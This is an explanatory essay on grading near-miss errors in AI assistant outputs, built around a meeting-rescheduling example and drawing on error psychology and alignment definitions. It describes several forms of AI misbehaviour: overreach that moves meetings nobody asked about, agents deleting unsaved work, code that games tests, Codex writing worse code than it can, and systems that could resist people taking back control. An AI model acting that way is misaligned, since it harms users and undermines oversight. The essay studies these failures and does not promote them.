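# How to grade near-miss errors in AI outputs against user intent

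## What is a near-miss error?

A near-miss error is an AI output that does most of what the user wanted but fails in a small, identifiable way. Examples include a translation with one wrong date and a program that works except in leap years. Graders have to decide how much credit such an output deserves, which is hard because the same small fault can be trivial for one user and serious for another. The decision matters more now that assistants edit calendars and send mail themselves, whereas earlier ones only produced text that the user could read before acting on it.

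Take a user who tells an assistant, "Move my Thursday meeting with Dana to Friday afternoon and let her know." The assistant has access to the user's calendar and mail. It might do any of the following:

- A. It moves the meeting to Friday at 3 p.m. and tells Dana, but the note to her begins "Hi Dayna".
- B. It moves the meeting to Friday at 11:30 a.m. and tells Dana the new time.
- C. It cancels the meeting and writes to Dana to propose a phone call on Friday instead.
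- D. It moves every meeting the user has on Thursday, Dana's included, to Friday afternoon, and tells Dana.

The user wanted none of these, though each is closely related to the request. A is a near miss by any definition, and B probably is. C and D are harder to classify because "what the user wanted" covers several things.

### Layers of intent

User intent here means what the user wanted from the request, including the goal behind it and any unstated constraints. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions in which software developers worked with AI coding agents. They distinguish instructions (what the developer explicitly asks for) from intentions (what the developer actually wants). In one of their examples, an agent took a request for pagination to mean infinite scrolling, which was a plausible interpretation, but the developer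 wanted separate pages to click through.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which describes the values and behavior Anthropic wants from its Claude models, divides what a user wants into immediate desires, final goals and "background desiderata". A model should interpret immediate desires "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so a single word would be too literal a reply. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want its content rewritten, so rewriting it would be too liberal. Final goals are the aims behind the request. A user who asks for one bug to be fixed wants the whole program to work, so the model should point out other bugs it notices, though not necessarily fix them. Background desiderata are standards that users might not mention even if asked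 to spell out their goals, such as staying in the programming language they are already using.

Put together, these distinctions give four layers. For the meeting request they look like this.

The literal instruction is what the wording of a request requires. If a user asks an assistant to move a meeting to Friday afternoon and let Dana know, the assistant could satisfy the wording by choosing a 5:45 p.m. slot on a Friday three weeks away and telling Dana that the meeting has moved, without saying when it will be.

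The immediate wish is what a sensible colleague would understand the user to want, in this case this coming Friday, at an ordinary hour, with the new time in the note.

The final goal is the reason for the meeting. Suppose the user has to agree on a budget with Dana by the end of the week.

The unstated constraints are everything the user would have thought too obvious to say. Both people should be free at the new time, the other meetings should stay where they are, and the note should be fit to send under the user's name.

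| Output | Literal instruction | Immediate wish | Final goal | Unstated constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Met | Met | Met | Narrow miss: the name |
| B | Narrow miss: morning | Narrow miss: right day, wrong half of it | Met if both can attend | Depends on both calendars |
| C | Far off: no meeting moved | Far off | Close, if Dana takes the call | Far off: a meeting is gone |
| D | Met, with additions | Met for Dana's meeting | Met | Far off: other people's meetings moved |

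C and D fail in opposite ways. A grader who looks only at the final goal could call C a near miss, since the budget may well get settled by phone on Friday. A grader who checks only the wording would find nothing missing from D. Calling an output "close" is therefore of little use unless the grader specifies what it is close to.

The user can also word a request wrongly. *Design rules based on analyses of human error*, a paper on slips by computer users, deals with cases where the user's intention was proper but the result did not match it. A user who types "Thursday" but means "Tuesday" has made such an error, and an assistant that follows the text exactly will not do what the user wanted.

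Askell and Carlsmith set limits on both how literally and how liberally an assistant should interpret a request. If a user asks for code edits so that "the tests don't fail", and the model finds no general solution, it should say so rather than write code that detects the tests and forces them to pass, because the user presumably wants working code. But the model also should not assume too much about what the user "really" wants, and it should respect the user's right to make decisions within their own purview. Output C breaks this second limit because the user may have had a reason for wanting a meeting, and the assistant settled the question without asking. When a request is truly ambiguous, as it would be if there were two Thursday meetings with Dana, the model should ask. The same document lists needless clarifying questions on simple tasks as a fault, which probably covers asking what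 "afternoon" means.

This is one developer's statement of what it wants from its models, and it acknowledges that their behavior may fall short. The statement also leaves the weighing of the layers to judgment, so a grader who wants a numerical score has to choose the weights.

### Three uses of the term

The better-known meaning of "near miss", used in safety engineering, is an incident that could have caused harm but did not. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer on patient safety from a US government agency, gives the example of a nurse who hands a patient pills meant for his roommate. The patient notices that the pills are not his, does not take them and alerts the nurse. Nobody is harmed, but the nurse's action was not close to correct. Under this definition, a near miss differs from a preventable injury only in its outcome, which depends on luck or early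 detection. Woodier, Burnett and Sampson (2024), in *Updating Eindhoven*, asked healthcare professionals, regulators and people from other high-reliability industries what a near miss is, and found no clear agreement even among these specialists.

In machine learning, the term "near miss" goes back to Patrick Winston's MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970). Winston's program learned concepts from scenes built of toy blocks, and a near miss was a negative example that closely resembled a positive one. Ideally the two differed in only one respect, because the program could then identify which feature the concept required. *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* (McLure, Friedman and Forbus, 2015) describes a system that finds such pairs itself, whereas Winston relied on a teacher to label them. For example, if two blocks touch in the near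 miss but not in the arch, the system hypothesizes that touching rules out an arch. Its best accuracy at distinguishing map features such as isthmuses and straits was 77%, compared with 62% without near misses.

Teachers and examiners use the term for an answer that is almost correct, such as a long multiplication with one digit carried wrongly. This report uses that sense for AI outputs from here on. The different senses can lead to different judgments of the same event. If the user notices output D on the screen and reverses it before any invitation goes out, a safety engineer would record a near miss because the error did no harm. A grader would still have to assess an output that moved a whole day's meetings. Winston's near miss always falls outside the concept, whereas an examiner may well pass an almost correct answer. Whether a system that gives such an answer still counts as aligned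 with its user is a separate question. As with Winston's near misses, a grader should be able to point to the difference between the output and a correct one, so an output that only seems vaguely unsatisfactory does not yet qualify.

### Slips, misreadings and overreach

At least two different errors could have produced the same calendar entry in output B. The assistant may have understood "Friday afternoon" correctly but got a time-zone conversion wrong. That would be a slip, an error in carrying out a request that the system had understood. Or the assistant may have taken the phrase to mean any time on Friday and chosen the earliest gap. That would be a misreading, an error caused by misunderstanding what the user meant.

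The word "slip" comes from the psychology of human error. After reviewing about 1,000 recorded incidents, Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined it as an action the person did not intend. In one of his examples, a driver means to turn off for the fish store but follows the habitual route home. Norman did not count a badly chosen goal as a slip. The psychologist James Reason makes a similar distinction in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, where a slip is an action that does not go as planned and a "mistake" is one that follows an inadequate plan. For example, a doctor who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, while one who uses the wrong formula to calculate the dose has made a mistake.

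These definitions need some adjustment for AI assistants. In Norman's cases, one person both forms the intention and acts on it. With an assistant, the user forms the intention and the system acts on it, and misreadings arise in the handover between them. A misreading is also narrower than Reason's mistake. His 1990 definition, which *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* reproduces, covers both a badly chosen objective and badly chosen means. Suppose the assistant understands the request perfectly but carries it out by deleting the old invitation and creating a new one, so that Dana first receives an alarming cancellation. Reason would presumably call that a mistake. Under the definitions used here it is a slip, because the assistant understood the request.

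Overreach is doing more than the user asked for or permitted, and output D is a clear example. The label describes what the system did, not why, so an overreach can also be a misreading or a slip. If the assistant read "my Thursday meeting" as "my Thursday meetings", D is both an overreach and a misreading. The two often occur together. Tang and colleagues identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what a coding agent had done, and gave each episode one or more labels. Agents had misread the developer's intent in 27% of episodes, attempted the right task but written faulty code (which is close to a slip) in 18%, and overreached in 10%. Of the overreaching episodes, 39% also involved a misreading.

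The system is not always responsible for a misreading. In 44% of the misreadings, the developer had left an important gap in the request, and the agent filled it with something plausible but wrong.

Violations of an explicit constraint were the largest category in the study, at 38%. Output B would probably belong there, since the user said "afternoon". This category describes the error the user can see without identifying its cause. In about 27% of all episodes, the cause could not be determined from the logs, and for faulty code the figure was close to half. A grader who has only the output and the conversation often can't determine whether an error was a slip or a misreading, so "cannot tell" is a legitimate entry on the grading sheet.

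### Severity

Severity is how bad an error is, judged by its effect on meaning, use or outcome. Graders need to mark it separately from the cause. Reason observes that an error's result depends more on the circumstances than on the psychology behind it. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassing, but the same sort of fumble with a control at Chernobyl in 1986 was a necessary part of a catastrophe. He warns against a "false symmetry" in which managers, journalists and lawyers infer a monumental blunder from a terrible result. Graders face the same temptation. If Dana is on a plane at 11:30 and the budget lapses, B starts to look like a gross misunderstanding, though a botched time conversion would have produced the same entry.

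The visible size of an error is not a better guide. The misspelling in A adds one letter to a name. In B, changing two characters, from "11:30 a.m." to "1:30 p.m.", would have given the user an acceptable slot.

Tang and colleagues recorded severity separately from cause. In 90.5% of their episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust. Another 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes, or 0.07%, did damage that was hard to reverse. Most of those 11 involved an agent crossing a clear limit on its authority, for instance by rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work. Faulty code did damage in 25% of its episodes, about three times the overall rate, even though the agent was working on the right task. These figures cover only errors that developers objected to in the conversation, not small faults they fixed themselves, so the true share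 of minor errors is probably higher.

### Measuring agreement between graders

Cause and severity are both judgments, and trained people differ on such judgments. According to PSNet, experienced reviewers of hospital records usually reach only moderate agreement even on whether an adverse event occurred.

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which two graders give the same grade. Suppose two graders each sort the same 100 outputs into "harmless" and "harmful". If both grade 45 outputs harmless and both grade 35 harmful, percent agreement is 80%.

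Some of that agreement would have come about by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts it:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose the first grader called 50 of the 100 outputs harmless and the second called 60 harmless. If each had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would both have said harmless in 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of cases and both harmful in 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, for an expected agreement of 0.50. With an observed agreement of 0.80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, so the graders achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the graders agreed less often than chance would predict.

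Studies do not all report the same measure, so their figures are not directly comparable. Tang and colleagues report percent agreement, which averaged 0.78 between their two human annotators. They avoid kappa because very unequal categories can lower it even when annotators nearly always agree.

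## Is a system that errs slightly still aligned with its user?

Researchers mainly use the word "aligned" to describe either what a system is trying to do or what it brings about. If a user wants an afternoon booking and an assistant sincerely tries to make one but books 11:30 a.m., the assistant is aligned in the first sense but not the second.

### Alignment as trying

Paul Christiano gave the best-known definition of alignment based on a system's aims in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). He wrote that an AI system A is aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He later called this property "intent alignment", for instance in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan.

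Christiano compares such a system to a human assistant who is doing their best. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it without realizing that the person they work for would mind. Learning more about that person would make the assistant better at the job but not more aligned in Christiano's sense, because he uses the word only for motives, not knowledge or ability.

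In Christiano's example, A believes that H likes apples and goes to the store to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano calls this behavior aligned because his definition requires only that A be "trying to do what H wants" in the *de dicto* sense (about what is said), meaning that A aims to do what H wants, whatever that turns out to be. A would fail under the *de re* reading (about the thing), which requires A to be trying to get the particular thing H wants, in this case oranges. Christiano accepts that the de re reading would be defensible, but he likes it less because it would bring in many problems that he considers less urgent and that probably call for different techniques.

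A system can be intent-aligned and still err slightly, and it can also produce a flawless output without being intent-aligned. Suppose an assistant's only aim is to keep Thursdays empty. When the user tells it to move a Thursday meeting with Dana, it picks Friday at 3 p.m. and writes her a perfect note. The user gets exactly what they wanted, but the assistant would have moved the meeting even if the user had told it not to.

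Slips and honest misreadings are both compatible with alignment under this definition, so output B, the 11:30 booking, is too, whichever of the two caused it. Overreach is harder to classify. The assistant in output D was still trying to do what the user wanted if it misread "meeting" as "meetings", but not if it knew the user wanted one meeting moved but cleared the rest of the day anyway because it judged that tidier.

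Christiano applies the same standard to clarifying questions. An aligned assistant decides whether to ask about apples and oranges by estimating how much the choice matters to H, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be. These estimates can also be wrong. An assistant that books 11:30 without checking may have underestimated how much the user cared about keeping the morning free, and Christiano would count that as another honest mistake.

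He uses motives to decide whether a system is aligned because the failure he worries about most has little to do with honest mistakes. He described the stereotypical bad case to Filan as an AI system that wants paperclips while humanity wants to flourish, and that is far more competent than the people it has to compromise with. Teaching that system more about what people like would not help.

### Testing whether a model could have done better

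It is unclear whether a language model has intentions at all, which makes a definition based on trying hard to apply. In 2021, OpenAI researchers proposed a substitute that they could measure. They developed it for Codex, an early model for writing computer code. Suppose a model gives output Y where the user would prefer output X. The researchers called the model intent misaligned if two further conditions hold:

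- The model is capable of producing X.
- The model is capable of telling situations where the user wants X from situations where the user wants Y.

They offered these as sufficient conditions for misalignment, without claiming that every misaligned model would meet them. They describe a model that fails because it lacks the ability as incompetent rather than misaligned.

In the technical sense used here, a model is "capable" of a task if someone can get it to do the task by rewording the prompt, training it a little more, or using another technique that draws out an ability it already has. A model also counts as capable of a task if it can do a second task that requires the ability to do the first.

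OpenAI trained Codex to predict the next piece of text in existing code. The researchers thought it was better described as "trying" to continue a file in keeping with what came before than as trying to help the user. A file with mistakes is most likely to continue with more mistakes, so they expected Codex to follow bad code with more bad code even when it could do better.

Researchers gave Codex prompts containing code with subtle bugs, such as a loop that runs one time too many or a single mistyped character. Code like this often runs without an error message but returns a wrong answer, so the bugs were themselves near misses. Codex wrote worse code after these prompts than after prompts with high-quality code. An instruction to write correct code helped a little but did not close the gap. The gap was larger in larger models, which suggested to the researchers that the problem would persist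 or get worse as models grew.

The evidence for the first condition is good, since the same models wrote better code when the examples were better. The second condition rests on the researchers' assumption that they could easily train the model to detect an instruction to write correct code, from which they inferred that it could tell when a user did not want bugs. They also considered whether the model wrote worse code because the input was unfamiliar, but thought this unlikely to matter much because the public code in its training data contained plenty of similar bugs.

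Codex made other errors that looked just as careless but seem to have come from a lack of ability. One request was for a function that adds 3 to y, subtracts 4 from both x and w, and returns the product of the four numbers. Codex left w unchanged and multiplied only two of them. In separate tests, each added operation cut the model's success rate by a factor of roughly two to three. Someone who saw only the finished code would have trouble telling these failures from the ones that buggy prompts caused.

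A grader could apply the test to output B with a few extra prompts. The first would ask the assistant for a slot between 1 and 5 p.m. on Friday. If the assistant finds one, it was capable of a better output. The grader could then ask whether 11:30 a.m. is acceptable when the user says "Friday afternoon", and ask again for a user who says "any time Friday". If the assistant answers no to the first question and yes to the second, it can tell the two situations apart, and B counts as intent misaligned.

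That verdict is too harsh on occasional errors. An assistant that converts time zones correctly 99 times out of 100 still meets both conditions for misalignment when it fails, though few people would say that it chose to do worse. The Codex paper compared error rates across many prompts, and a grader needs similar evidence, for example from running the same request repeatedly. The result also depends on how thoroughly the grader tests, because someone who tries fifty rewordings will uncover more hidden abilities than someone who tries two, and will therefore find more misalignment.

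The experiment is now mainly of historical interest as a description of model behavior. Developers now routinely train assistants on human feedback, which the Codex researchers had suggested as a possible remedy. OpenAI's later testing has also had a different purpose. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented a suite of tests for how well models follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. A model could fail such a test because it is unable to comply, so a low score would not show that it could have done better.

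### Judging by outcome

Most users care more about the result than the system's motive. Some alignment researchers therefore contrast intent alignment with "outcome alignment", which means that a system's effects match what people want. The contrast is more complicated when the user's request and deeper goals differ, as in output C, where the phone call might still settle the budget.

An outcome definition is practical because a grader can check it against the calendar and the sent mail. Its main drawback is that it mixes up aims and abilities. A better time-zone converter would make the assistant more "aligned" without changing its aims. One proposed remedy is to compare outcomes at a fixed level of difficulty. For output B, a grader would ask whether the assistant served the user as well as it does on other equally hard tasks.

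Developers often use "misaligned" in the outcome sense. Safety documentation for an AI agent that operates websites used the word for cases where the model makes a harmful mistake. One reader objected that misalignment ought to mean doing harm on purpose. Another suspected that the wording reflected a view that grouping deliberate harm with mistakes is a reasonable starting point for building safeguards. Grouping them seems right for safeguards, since a confirmation screen before the assistant deletes anything protects the user in either case, but it's less useful for diagnosis. Tang and colleagues also use the word broadly in their study of coding sessions, counting whatever led a developer to push back as misalignment.

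*Addressing Misalignment*, an online summary of an approach to AI safety, gives a definition between these two. It counts a harmful output as misalignment if the harm came from "intrinsic reasons" that the system's designers would not endorse, meaning factors that the system could in principle have predicted. If the harm came from something the system could not have known, the output was a mistake. For example, if the assistant moves the meeting to 3 p.m. and Dana has a doctor's appointment then that appears on no calendar, the clash is a mistake. But the assistant needed no hidden information to know that 11:30 is in the morning, so if the 11:30 booking does any harm, it counts as misalignment under this definition, even if a botched conversion caused it.

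### OpenAI's categories of error

The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) sorts the risks from OpenAI's models into three categories by source. Under "misaligned goals", the assistant pursues the wrong objective. This can happen when it misunderstands the task, as when a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. Under "execution errors", the assistant understands the task but makes mistakes in carrying it out, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine. The third category, harmful instructions, covers harm the assistant causes by doing what someone tells it to do.

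The distinction between misaligned goals and execution errors is close to the one between a misreading and a slip. In the apples example, the buyer misunderstood what H wanted, which would be a misaligned goal on OpenAI's list but an honest mistake by an aligned assistant on Christiano's account. The two could agree on everything the buyer believed and did, so they differ mostly in how they use the word "aligned". The difference still matters for grading, because a report that "12% of outputs were misaligned" could mean very different things depending on which definition the graders used.

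OpenAI separated misaligned goals from execution errors because the two problems have different remedies. It recommended that the assistant address misaligned goals by working out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and asking where appropriate. The remedies for execution errors were limiting side effects and expressing uncertainty. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the document, called the categories reasonable but "misaligned goals" too broad, and suggested subdividing that category according to why the model was trying to do the wrong thing.

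OpenAI took the opposite approach when it replaced the 2025 edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presented the new document, which is organized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the new list of risks consists of third-party manipulation, harmful instructions from users or developers, and failures originating with GPT, and no longer separates misaligned goals from execution errors. Mowshowitz would have kept them apart, which seems the better choice for grading near misses. If a GPT model produced outputs A to D, all four would now belong in the same category.

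The new edition agrees with Anthropic's constitution on output C. A passage Mowshowitz quotes warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

The table applies the main definitions to the four outputs. Many of the entries depend on what caused the error.

| Output | Was it trying to do what the user wanted? | Could it have done better, and told the difference? | Did the user get what they wanted? | Risk category in the 2025 Model Spec |
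|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Hi Dayna" | Yes, if the spelling was a slip | Almost certainly, so misaligned on a strict reading | Yes, apart from the name | Execution error |
| B. Friday, 11:30 a.m. | Yes, for a failed conversion or an honest misreading | Probably, so misaligned | Partly: right day, wrong time | Execution error if the conversion failed, misaligned goal if it misread "afternoon" |
| C. Meeting canceled, call proposed | Only if it believed the user would want this | Probably, so misaligned | No, though the budget may get settled | Misaligned goal |
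| D. All Thursday meetings moved | Yes if it read "meetings", no if it knew better | Misaligned only if it can tell "meeting" from "meetings" | No | Misaligned goal if it misread the request |

Output A shows why the Codex test suits patterns of behavior better than single outputs. On a strict reading, one stray letter makes the assistant misaligned, because it can surely spell "Dana" and can recognize that people want their names spelled correctly. Output D does far more damage, but it does not count as misaligned if the assistant really cannot distinguish a singular from a plural.

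### Reading intentions from outside

Christiano calls his definition "extremely imprecise". He considers it unclear how to apply words such as "intention" and "motive" to an AI system, and finds the phrase "what H wants" even more troublesome. He also rejects inferring a system's motives from the objective that its developers trained it on. He argues by analogy that evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that a human's motive is to maximize it.

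In the discussion that followed his post, a critic argued that the imprecision goes deeper. The critic's example was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people value from their behavior. If the system starts from poor assumptions about how people behave, it may infer values that have nothing to do with theirs and then work hard for something nobody wants. The critic saw no clear boundary between a system that is trying to do what the user wants but is wrong about what that is, and one that is pursuing something unrelated. The apples example seems easy because apples and oranges are so alike, but the definition doesn't limit how wrong A's belief may be.

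Other ways of describing a system's aims have the same difficulty. In a related exchange, one researcher was dissatisfied with intent alignment because nobody has a good way to determine a black-box system's intentions. That researcher preferred to talk about "terminal values", the things a system values for their own sake, but another asked whether those were any easier to determine.

A more constructive reply is that intent alignment should show up in behavior over time. A system that is trying to help has a reason to find out what the user wants, so it should treat its beliefs about the user as provisional and gather information that improves them. Researchers have formalized this idea in "assistance games", in which the system keeps a range of hypotheses about what a person values and narrows it by interacting with them. By that standard, an assistant told once that 11:30 is not the afternoon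 should stop proposing mornings. Such learning is only suggestive evidence of alignment, though, because an assistant optimizing only for the user's approval would behave the same way.

### Well-meant mistakes can be catastrophic

The same critic pointed out that good intentions do not limit the damage a capable system can do. It could carry out a sophisticated plan meant to benefit the user and ruin them. Defenders of the definition agreed that this was possible in theory but thought it would be surprising, especially if developers trained the system to be corrigible, meaning roughly that it accepts correction. They added that it would be hard to call a system intent aligned if it could predict that the user would forbid an irreversible action and took the action anyway.

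The critic had two answers. First, the system might fail to predict the user's objection, or the user might approve the action because someone had manipulated them. Second, if safety also requires corrigibility, then intent alignment is not sufficient. The second answer seems hard to resist, and Christiano's own text supports it, since he lists building an unaligned AI among the mistakes that an aligned AI could make. "Aligned" in his sense describes an assistant's motives, and a user deciding whether to give it access to their calendar also needs to know how often it errs and how badly.

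Christiano's definition divides the work of building a good AI system into getting its motivation right and making it competent. Another objection came from a commenter who found this division useful but worried that some urgent problems could look less important when classed under competence, such as helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AI systems. On a smaller scale, a grading team that classes every misreading as a mere competence problem may stop paying attention to misreadings, even when they do more harm than any of the assistant's other errors.

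### Small errors in an objective

The near misses discussed so far are errors in outputs. The misspelling in output A, for example, briefly embarrasses the user, and nothing in the assistant pushes it to misspell the name more badly next time. But if a system's objective, meaning the goal it acts on, is slightly wrong, the system may do more harm as it gets better at pursuing that objective.

In the 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that leaving out a single component of human values could make a future shaped by the rest almost worthless. In one of his examples, a mind that shared every human value except boredom (the dislike of repetition) might find the best experience available and replay it forever. Yudkowsky thought that more than one omission would be this destructive, but not that every omission would be.

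Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell formalized the idea in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a user values several features of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The system indefinitely optimizes an objective that includes some of these features but omits at least one. They proved that, under certain conditions, the user's overall utility eventually falls below any given level.

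In an invented example, an assistant divides an eight-hour Friday between m hours of meetings and q hours of uninterrupted work, so m + q = 8. The user values both, and the day is worth log₂ m + log₂ q to them, so losing time of either kind hurts more when less of it is left. The assistant's objective is log₂ m alone, because whoever wrote it forgot about uninterrupted work.

| Hours of meetings (m) | Hours of uninterrupted work (q) | Assistant's score | Value to the user |
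|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1.00 | 3.58 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.58 | 3.58 |
| 7 | 1 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| 7.5 | 0.5 | 2.91 | 1.91 |
| 7.75 | 0.25 | 2.95 | 0.95 |

At first the incomplete objective serves the user well, since going from two hours of meetings to four raises both the assistant's score and the value to the user. A grader who checked the assistant's work at that stage would find nothing wrong. After that, the assistant's score keeps rising while the value to the user falls. In the last two rows, each halving of the uninterrupted time lowers the value to the user by at least 0.9 points and raises the assistant's score by 0.1 or less. The time can be halved indefinitely, so the loss has no limit in this formula.

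The conclusion depends on the assumptions. If a day without any uninterrupted work did only a fixed amount of harm, the loss would stop there. An assistant that settled for a good enough calendar would never reach the bottom rows. A model trained on a flawed objective also does not necessarily pursue that objective, for the reason Christiano gave about humans and reproductive fitness. The calendar model shows how a small omission can become a large loss, but not how often this happens with real assistants.

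Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that results can be better if the user can update the objective as the system works. In the example, a user who checks the calendar after each added hour and objects at the fifth hour of meetings ends up with a value of 3.91, which is 0.09 below the best possible.

This protection works only if the user notices the problem while it can still be fixed. A commenter on Christiano's post observed that what counts as "reversible" depends on what someone values. The user could move every meeting in output D back to Thursday within a minute, but that would not help a colleague who had already canceled a trip to be free on Friday. Christiano described a much larger version of the problem to Filan. If people hand most of their important thinking over to AI systems, they may have no other way to get things done as efficiently, and by the time they want to take the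 work back, the systems may be able to stop them.

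## Can a near miss show that the system understood the request?

A near miss usually shows that the system understood part of the request. Output B put the meeting with Dana on Friday at 11:30 a.m., so the assistant found the right meeting, chose the right day and told the right person. An assistant that understood none of the request would be very unlikely to get all three right by luck. It is much harder to tell from the output whether the assistant understood "afternoon".

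### Faulty procedures in children's arithmetic

Research on school arithmetic gives the best reason to think that errors can reveal understanding. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a pupil who added 41 + 9 and 216 + 13 correctly but gave 1,345 as the answer to 328 + 917, 100 too many. The pupil added 8 and 7, wrote down 5 and correctly added the carried 1 to the tens column, but then added it again to the hundreds column. A child who keeps track of carries on their fingers could make this mistake by forgetting to bend a finger back.

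This explanation also accounts for the pupil's correct answers. In 41 + 9 there is no third column for the carry to reach, and 216 + 13 has no carry. It also predicts new errors, such as answering 683 instead of 583 for 456 + 127.

Brown and colleagues found that pupils follow procedures remarkably well, but often follow the wrong ones. Teachers commonly assume that pupils make such errors because they are bad at following procedures. One boy, whenever a column added up to ten or more, wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other one. His teacher spent much of a school year believing that he answered at random. He was once asked how far a family would travel in total if they had driven 2,975 miles and had 1,828 to go. He understood the question and added the numbers, but his method gave 3,191 instead of 4,803. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble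 with word problems as well.

Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, developed this into a system that explains why a pupil makes a mistake, whereas an ordinary marker only identifies it. Norman's and Reason's work on slips supports the same kind of inference. A person who makes a slip had the right intention, so a grader who can show that an error was a slip also shows that the system understood the request.

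However, diagnosis often fails. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that programs of this kind could not diagnose about half the children they analyzed. *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics* (Feldman, Cho and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that had more success with answers from about 300 students. It reproduced 86% of the answers that contained clear systematic mistakes, but only 13% of all answers contained such mistakes.

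### One wrong answer can fit several rules

Even a tidy error can have more than one explanation. Ben-Zeev gives the example of a pupil who writes 63 − 29 = 46. The usual diagnosis is that the pupil subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column. But a pupil who knows how to borrow could get the same answer by misremembering 13 − 9 as 6 and then forgetting to reduce the other 6 to 5. More sums would help to distinguish these explanations, but not always conclusively. Young and O'Shea (1981), in *Errors in Children's Subtraction*, offered a simpler explanation for the errors that Brown and Burton had analyzed, in which pupils leave out a rule or bring in one from another kind of arithmetic.

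The philosopher Saul Kripke found a more general version of this problem in Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. In Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out that 68 + 57 = 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum the person had done before fits both rules. If they meant quus, 125 is a mistake. An answer of 5 could be either a mistake in addition or a correct use of quus.

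Kripke objects to the idea that a person's meaning depends on how they would answer other sums, because people are disposed to make mistakes. Some regularly forget to carry, for example. If the rule someone follows were whatever they would answer, those people would be following a different rule flawlessly, and nobody could make a systematic mistake.

Kripke's skeptic concludes that no fact about the person settles which rule they meant. Many philosophers reject this conclusion, and many scholars deny that it was Wittgenstein's view. Graders can leave that dispute open because they can ignore most rival rules, which are as contrived as quus, but some rival rules are not contrived. If the user's calendar shows working hours from 7 a.m. to 4 p.m., an assistant that takes "afternoon" to mean the second half of the working day will treat 11:30 as the earliest acceptable time. It would then have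 produced output B by correctly following a rule the user didn't mean.

### Potemkin understanding

Kripke also considered how a teacher decides that a child can add. The child may get some of the larger sums wrong, but the mistakes have to look like attempts at addition. Graders who judge an AI system in the same way assume that its errors resemble human ones. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues challenged that assumption in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025).

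Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work on people because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who believes a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the error. They call a minimal set of such questions a "keystone" if no person could answer all of them correctly without understanding the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone correctly but misjudges the concept elsewhere. The name refers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

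In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to rhyme when completing a poem in that scheme, and then correctly judged that its words did not rhyme.

To find out how common this is, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model first had to define the concept, and this definition served as the keystone. If it was correct, the model then had to use the concept in three ways: classifying examples, generating an example that met certain constraints, and editing an example so that it did or did not fit the concept.

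The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the generation tasks, 40% of the editing tasks and about 28% of the classification tasks. The paper reports the classification rate as 0.55 because it scales that figure so that guessing scores 1.

Another test checked whether the models' answers were consistent. Each model generated an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, classified its own output as one or the other. On the same scale, where guessing scores 1, the average was 0.22, so the two answers conflicted about 11% of the time. The rate was about 32% for GPT-4o and less than 2% for o3-mini.

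The keystone is the weakest part of the design, because a correct definition may not prove understanding even in people. Plenty of students can recite a definition that they cannot apply. The researchers simulated a stricter keystone that also required several correct classifications, but success on further questions improved only modestly. They also considered whether people might fail the same tasks, and gave examples of errors that a person who understood the concept would not make. Scores from people who took the same test would have been more convincing.

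Their definition of understanding is also too strict for grading near misses. It requires the model to be right about every possible example, so by that standard a poet who miscounts one syllable does not understand haikus. GPT-4o's failed rhyme could be a slip. When a person explains a rule, breaks it and then notices the breach, we usually conclude that they knew the rule and carried it out badly. Mancoridis and colleagues consider this combination of answers impossible to reconcile with human understanding. That seems too strong for a single case, though the failures are too frequent for occasional slips to explain them well. The models tested are from 2024 and early 2025, so current systems may do better.

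### Tests that separate slips from misreadings

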